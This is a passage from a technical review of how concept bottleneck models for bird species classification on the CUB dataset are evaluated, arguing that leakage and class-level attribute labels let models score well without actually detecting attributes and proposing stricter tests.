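where $z$ is the feature vector, $w_j$ holds the weights for attribute $j$, and $\theta_j$ is the angle between them. A longer $z$ pushes many scores to extremes at once, even if the angles stay the same. When they fixed both lengths at 1, species accuracy fell from 39.8% to 3.4%, while concept accuracy barely changed (82.8% to 81.6%). But their patch models and the whole-picture model also ignore length, and the latter still reached 72%. Length may help a standard CBM to separate species, but scores can carry plenty of species information without it.

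### Leakage, and why rounding does not remove it

Researchers use the term leakage when a model's attribute scores contain information about the class beyond what the attributes themselves provide. Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues demonstrated leakage with handwritten digits in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (2021). They trained a network to score whether a digit was a 4 and whether it was a 5, using pictures that contained neither. Both attributes were always absent, so they couldn't help distinguish odd digits from even ones. Yet a second network that received only the two scores classified digits as odd or even with 69% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. It could do this because the scores varied slightly with how much each digit resembled a 4 or a 5.

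Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez (2022), in *Addressing Leakage in Concept Bottleneck Models*, give the example of cats and dogs, which both have fur and a tail. If a model scores fur slightly higher than tail for cats, and the reverse for dogs, its class predictor can tell them apart by comparing the two scores. Havasi and colleagues argue that rounding the scores to 0 or 1 prevents this, because both scores are then 1 for either animal.

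Rounding works in that example because cats and dogs have the same attributes, but no two species in CUB have the same class-level labels. The rounded scores can therefore still identify a species, and eight well-chosen yes-or-no attributes would be enough to tell 200 species apart. If a model recognises a black tern by its head and then outputs the attributes listed for black terns, the scores may all be close to 0 or 1 already, and rounding would barely change them.

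The probes confirm this. With class-level labels, rounding the scores lowers the probe's accuracy by only 0.1 points for the CEM and 0.6 for the CBM. With per-image labels, rounding lowers it by 13 points for the CEM, to 38.8%, which is close to the reference figure. Much of the species information in that CEM's scores was therefore in their exact values.

Choosing the row of the species table closest to the CEM's rounded scores gives the right species about as often as the trained probe does. That row differs from the scores on only 3.9 attributes on average, while the workers' answers differ from the row for the bird's species on about 20. The CEM's lists therefore look much more like entries in the table than like people's descriptions of photographs. Any model that fits class-level labels well would produce such lists, whether or not it uses a lookup.

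The best model from Havasi and colleagues predicts each attribute from the photograph and the attributes it has already predicted, and passes on only zeros and ones. It got all 112 class-level attributes right for 81.4% of the test photographs, and named the species correctly for 81.7%. They present the 81.4% as a large gain in concept accuracy, but a lookup predictor would also produce two nearly equal figures, and a detector would struggle to get every attribute right for birds with hidden tails or unusual colours. Once the first few attributes point to a species, this kind of model can infer the rest from them.

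Mahinpei and colleagues had already warned that rounded scores can reveal more than intended. They divided pictures of digits using 100 random yes-or-no rules that had no meaning to a person. The yes-or-no answers, with no scores in between, were enough to tell odd digits from even ones 78% of the time. *Eliminating Information Leakage in Hard Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) also warns that rounded scores can leak information through irrelevant concepts.

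Class-level labels can even make leakage disappear from a formal measure. *Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) defines leakage as the information that the scores $\hat{c}$ add about the class $y$ once the yes-or-no attributes $c$ are known:

$$I(y; \hat{c} \mid c) = H(y \mid c) - H(y \mid \hat{c}, c),$$

where $H$ is the uncertainty that remains about the class. If $c$ stands for the class-level labels, they identify the species, so no uncertainty remains and both terms are zero. The measure then reports no leakage for any model, including a pure lookup. If $c$ stands for the model's own rounded scores, the measure captures only what rounding removes, which on class-level CUB is very little.

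### A defence of some leakage

*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) argues that models often need some leakage, because lists of attributes are usually incomplete and a model limited to them will be inaccurate. For example, CUB's usual list has no attribute for a cardinal's red feathers.

Espinosa Zarlenga calls leakage benign if the extra information makes up for what the attributes leave out, and if the information about each attribute stays in a known part of the model's representation, so that a user can change it without destroying the rest. To encourage this, Espinosa Zarlenga adds a term to the training loss that penalises wrong species predictions made after all the attributes have been replaced by their labels.

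The main experiment uses a version of CUB with only 22 attributes. An independent CBM, which has little leakage, reached 47.6% species accuracy. A model with the same 22 scores plus 500 values that could carry any information reached 73.3% when trained with the new term. The two models had almost the same attribute AUC (0.94). For each species, their class predictors shared on average 4.3 of their five most heavily weighted inputs, nearly as many as two independent CBMs trained from different starting points (4.5). Simulated corrections also raised the leaky model's accuracy, contrary to the claim by Havasi and colleagues that leakage makes corrections ineffective.

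The defence is convincing on accuracy, but it doesn't settle whether the scores describe the photograph. Both the AUC and the simulated corrections in this experiment use class-level labels, so a model that infers attributes from the species can do well on both. The second condition concerns where information is located inside the model, not which part of the bird it comes from. Espinosa Zarlenga accepts that shortcuts, such as using the head to predict the tail, are a legitimate concern, but treats them as a general problem of neural networks and sets them aside.

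Saralajew and colleagues agree that some leakage can be benign and don't want to remove every source of extra accuracy. They say researchers should find out where the accuracy comes from before crediting it to the attributes. Users can at least see that an explanation is partial when the extra values are in a separate channel, but not when species information is inside a score labeled "black wing".

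The two papers also disagree about whether CUB's attributes are complete. Espinosa Zarlenga calls the 112-attribute version complete by construction, while Saralajew and colleagues call CUB incomplete. Both are right, but about different labels. The class-level attributes identify every species, so benign leakage has no missing information to supply. The workers' descriptions of single photographs identify at most 37.5% of the birds, so a model that relied on attributes of that quality would need other information to identify the rest.

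## Which tests can show that a model detects an attribute?

To separate attribute detection from species recognition, a test must either use birds whose attributes don't follow from their species, such as a brown-crowned female in a species labeled "black crown", or remove the evidence for the attribute or the species. Blurring a wing removes the direct evidence for its colour but leaves most of the evidence for the species. Leaving a species out of training removes the row of attributes that a model could copy after recognizing the species.

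Scoring ordinary test photographs against class-level labels does not show that a model detects an attribute, whichever formula is used to compute the score. Several measures that seem stricter than concept accuracy have the same weakness.

### Stricter formulas, same labels

A model can't score well on F1 or AUC by marking every attribute absent, but one that always identifies the right species and looks up its attribute labels still gets a perfect score on both.

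Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues proposed the concept alignment score for models such as the CEM, which represent each attribute with a vector. The idea is that photographs with similar vectors for "white wings" should have the same label for white wings. For each attribute $j$, the method sorts the test photographs into $\rho$ clusters by their vectors and calculates

$$h_j(\rho) = 1 - \frac{H(C_j \mid \Pi_j)}{H(C_j)},$$

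where $H(C_j)$ is the uncertainty about the label and $H(C_j \mid \Pi_j)$ is the uncertainty that remains once the cluster is known. If no cluster mixes the two labels, $h_j$ is 1. The final score is an average over all attributes and over cluster numbers from 2 up to the number of test photographs.

With class-level labels, vectors that identify only the species can score almost perfectly. With at least 200 clusters, each one can hold photographs of a single species, which all share a label. CUB has 5,794 test photographs, so about 97% of the possible cluster numbers are 200 or higher. If all cluster numbers count equally, the score would be at least about 0.97, even if the vector for "white wings" contained nothing about the wings in the photograph.

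Two other results from the same paper have this problem. The CEM's vectors for "white wings" formed separate groups for birds with and without the label, and birds of the same species were close together within each group. A lookup could also produce that pattern. The second result is that a simple classifier could predict the remaining attributes with 94.3% accuracy from the vectors of a CEM trained on 28 attributes. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues take this as a sign that the vectors are interpretable, but the remaining labels follow from the species, so vectors that identify the species would be enough to predict them.

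Park and colleagues measure interpretability with the concept alignment score, which fell from 84.3% to 58.4% on CUB when they flipped 40% of the training labels. Like their other results, this score measures agreement with the species table, not with the photographs.

A similarly named measure in *LogicCBMs* (2025) penalises a model for correctly detecting differences between birds of the same species. It averages the cosine similarity between the attribute scores of photographs from the same class, and higher is better. On CUB, an ordinary CBM scored 0.86 and the paper's own model scored 0.93. A lookup predictor that always names the right species would score 1. If a male and a female of one species each have 22 attributes and differ only in crown colour, a perfect detector would score 21/22, or 0.95, for that pair.

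### Swapping parts between models

In *Assessing Reliability of Symbol Detection in Concept Bottleneck Models*, Fumanal-Idocin and Andreu-Perez (2026) tested whether independently trained models use their attribute scores in the same way. They trained five joint CBMs on the usual 112 attributes, then connected each model's concept predictor to the class predictors of the other four. If one model's "striped wing" score encoded something else that was specific to that model, another model's class predictor would use the score incorrectly.

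Swapping the parts made almost no difference. The original models named 70.7% of the birds correctly, and the mixed pairs named 70.2%.

The same test did find private codes on artificial images of coloured shapes, when the attribute labels had little weight in training ($\lambda = 0.01$). The original models were right 99.6% of the time, but the mixed pairs were right only 20.5% of the time, about the same as guessing among the five classes. (Koh and colleagues also used 0.01 on CUB, but their formula adds up the errors on 112 attributes, so the two weights aren't directly comparable.)

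On CUB, though, models can share a code without detecting attributes, because all five models learned from the same species table. Given a black tern, two good lookup predictors would both output the black tern's row, and any class predictor that had learned the table could identify the species from it. The class predictors had learned the table, since they named the right species 99.5% of the time when given the class-level labels. Two good detectors would be just as interchangeable as two good lookup predictors.

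Fumanal-Idocin and Andreu-Perez also shuffled the attributes before passing them to the class predictors, whose accuracy fell to about 0.5%, the same as guessing. The class predictors therefore depend on which attributes are present, but shuffling would lower their accuracy just as much if the attributes were a row copied from the table.

Their third check used balanced accuracy, which averages a model's accuracy on "present" labels and its accuracy on "absent" labels. The mean over the 112 attributes was 0.91, and no attribute fell below their limit of 0.6. A lookup predictor that identified the species correctly 70.7% of the time would score about 0.92, assuming that each wrong species differs from the right one on 20 attributes, with 10 wrongly marked present and 10 wrongly marked absent. Fumanal-Idocin and Andreu-Perez conclude that attribute detection on CUB is "mostly reliable", but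 their tests show only that the models reliably reproduce the table.

One of their examples even looks like species recognition. For a photograph of a groove-billed ani, all five concept predictors were confident that the bird was black, but they disagreed about its legs and bill:

| Attribute | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Model 4 | Model 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grey legs | 0.02 | 0.58 | 0.97 | 0.03 | 0.99 |
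| All-purpose bill | 0.03 | 0.42 | 0.95 | 0.03 | 0.93 |

The models that predicted grey legs with confidence also predicted an all-purpose bill. The two scores would be unlikely to match so closely if the models had judged the legs and the bill separately. Models that were choosing between two species would produce this pattern, and the predicted species, shiny cowbird, was wrong. This is only one photograph, picked because the models disagreed about it. Researchers could check how common the pattern is without new labels.

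### Reference scores

An easy improvement is to report two other scores beside the model's. One is the score of a predictor that marks every attribute absent, which requires only the labels. The other is the score of a lookup predictor, which researchers can build by training an ordinary species classifier on the same photographs and copying the table row of the species it predicts. They should also try weighting the rows by the classifier's probabilities, since a weighted lookup can do better.

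*When Do Language-Grounded Explanations Help?*, the study of pain in sheep, uses the first kind of baseline. It also reports results for each concept, along with how common the concept is and how many examples there are.

If a model does no better than the lookup on class-level labels, its accuracy is no evidence that it detects attributes. If it does better, it may be detecting attributes or just recognising species more accurately. The comparison is more informative on labels that differ between birds of the same species, because a lookup based on species can't predict those differences.

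### Scoring within one species

Within-species scoring compares only photographs of the same species. For each attribute, it asks how often a bird that a worker marked as having the attribute gets a higher score than one without the mark. Let $n^+_{sj}$ and $n^-_{sj}$ be the numbers of marked and unmarked photographs of species $s$, and let $W_{sj}$ be the number of comparisons in which the marked photograph scores higher, with ties counting as half. Then

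$$\text{within-species AUC}_j = \frac{\sum_s W_{sj}}{\sum_s n^+_{sj}\, n^-_{sj}}.$$

In the earlier example, a species has 36 black-crowned males and 24 brown-crowned females. Workers marked a black crown on 34 of the males and, by mistake, on one female. A lookup predictor gives every bird a score of 0.9 for "black crown", while a perfect detector gives the males 0.9 and the females 0.1.

| Predictor | Accuracy on class-level labels | Accuracy on per-image labels | Within-species AUC |
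|---|---|---|---|
| Lookup | 100% | 58% | 0.50 |
| Detector | 60% | 95% | 0.95 |

Pairing each of the 35 marked photographs with each of the 25 unmarked ones gives 875 comparisons. The detector gives the marked bird a higher score in 782 of them, the same score in 91 and a lower score in 2. The lookup gives both birds the same score in every comparison. The lookup does better on class-level labels, while the detector does better on the other two measures.

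This test works only for attributes that really vary within a species. If all crows have black wings, any crow photo without the black-wing label was mislabeled by a worker, and even a perfect detector would score about 0.5.

*Explaining with Counter Visual Attributes and Examples* (2020) names two suitable species in CUB, the mallard and the red-breasted merganser, whose males and females look different. When its method selected mergansers by their attributes, it matched male mallards with male mergansers and female mallards with female mergansers. The method could not have done this if every mallard had the same attributes.

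Another limitation is that CUB has only about 29 test photographs per species. Even if half of them have the attribute, chance alone would typically move an uninformative predictor's AUC about 0.11 away from 0.5, so a reliable result would need many species.

A model can also have a within-species AUC above 0.5 without detecting the attribute. It might infer a black crown from the male's wing pattern. A weighted lookup might also be less certain of the species when the bird is female, and so give her a lower score for the black crown that the table lists. Researchers can check for this second effect by comparing the weighted lookup's within-species AUC with the model's. To rule out reliance on the wing pattern, they would have to hide or edit the crown.

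A first attempt could use existing labels. *CAT* (2024), a study of attacks on concept models, kept the workers' answers for each photograph and selected 116 attributes that appear in at least 500 photographs.

### Scoring on species left out of training

Zero-shot recognition tests models on classes missing from training, but the usual CUB split includes photographs of all 200 species in both the training and test sets. *Residual Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* still used that split in October 2026.

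*Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* is an exception. The researchers trained six attribute predictors on 4,745 photographs, leaving out Le Conte's and Savannah sparrows, the two species that participants later had to tell apart. A pretrained CLIP network turned each photograph into a list of numbers, and a separate simple classifier predicted each attribute from those numbers.

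They tested the predictors on 59 photographs of the two sparrows. In the table below, precision is the share of "present" predictions that were right, and recall is the share of "present" labels that the predictor found. The accuracy figures are calculated from these two measures.

| Attribute | Species that has it | Precision | Recall | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White throat | Savannah | 0.82 | 0.77 | 80% |
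| Buff breast | Le Conte's | 0.67 | 0.97 | 75% |
| Solid belly | Le Conte's | 0.93 | 0.45 | 71% |
| Striped breast | Savannah | 0.54 | 0.97 | 56% |
| Brown crown | Savannah | 0.50 | 0.30 | 49% |
| Buff nape | Le Conte's | 0.41 | 0.59 | 39% |

Each attribute belongs to only one of the two species, so guessing would be right about half the time. Three of the predictors did clearly better than that, the one for "striped breast" did only slightly better, and the other two did no better. The six predictors' combined F1 was 0.64, slightly lower than the 0.67 you would get by marking every attribute as present on every bird.

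These results are much worse than the usual scores on CUB, but the test was harder. It covered only attributes that differ between two similar sparrow species, and the labels were still class-level, so a Savannah sparrow was labeled as having a white throat even if its throat was hidden. The simple classifiers may also be worse at detecting attributes than a network trained to do so.

A high score wouldn't have proved detection either, because a lookup can copy the attributes of a similar species. The predictor for "striped breast" marked it as present on about 54 of the 59 birds, possibly because it had learned that sparrows usually have one. If the most similar training species differs on 20 of the 112 attributes, a lookup would still get the other 92 (82%) right. The most informative attributes to test are therefore those that distinguish a left-out species from its closest relatives in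 training.

The full model identified the right sparrow 81.4% of the time, a higher accuracy than any single attribute prediction reached. Its class predictor, which did train on the two sparrows, combined all six scores, so it could do well even though some scores were unreliable.

In the user study, 342 people classified photographs of these sparrows. They were right 73% of the time without help, 79% when they saw the model's species prediction, and 83% when they also saw the attributes and could change them. The difference between 79% and 83% was not statistically significant. Participants changed 33% of the wrong attributes but 5% of the right ones, so they could often recognise the model's mistakes when the relevant parts were visible.

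### What the audit recommends reporting

Saralajew and colleagues recommend publishing four things alongside species accuracy:

1. The accuracy of a probe that predicts the species from the attribute scores, and the gap between this and the model's own accuracy.
2. The information about the species in the model's internal vectors, if it has them.
3. The species accuracy of a classifier that receives only the human attribute labels.
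4. For models that show where each score comes from, tests of whether scores depend on the right part of the bird.

The first two tests concern how the model predicts the species. A lookup predictor could do very well on both, because its attribute scores would reveal which species it had recognised and it would need no hidden vectors.

The third, which is 37.5% on CUB, gives the first a point of comparison.

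Only the fourth item on the list tests attribute detection directly, and it need not be restricted to models with location maps. Saralajew and colleagues themselves blurred parts of the bird to test a CEM, which has no such maps. The list also omits lookup scores, within-species scoring and tests on held-out species.

### What the tests cost

The tests differ in what they require and in how a model could pass without detecting the attribute:

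| Test | What it requires | How a model could pass without detecting the attribute |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison with a lookup | An ordinary species classifier | By recognising species better than the classifier does |
| Within-species AUC | Labels for each photograph | By using other signs of sex or age |
| Left-out species | Training the model again without them | By copying attributes from a similar species |
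| Edited images | Generated pictures and careful filtering | By mistaking the edited bird for another species |
| Hiding a part | The position of each part | By using that part to recognise the species |

The last problem mainly affects the head. If hiding the crown lowers the score for "black crown", the model may have used the crown either to judge its colour or to recognise the species.

CUB already includes keypoints and the workers' answers, so hiding parts and doing a first round of within-species scoring require only computing time. *SUB* provides ready-made edited images, but they cover only 33 species and 17 of the usual 112 attributes.

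More reliable labels would take people time to produce. For the sparrow study, two of the researchers labeled the 20 photographs shown to participants. They agreed on 90% of their answers at first and resolved the rest by discussion.

At the original workers' average of 7.6 seconds per question, answering all 28 questions once for each of the 5,794 test photographs would take about 340 hours. Having three people each answer them for 500 photographs would take about 90 hours in total, or somewhat longer if they worked more carefully. If those photographs showed species whose members look different from one another, the answers could be used to score models within a species and to estimate how often the original workers were wrong.
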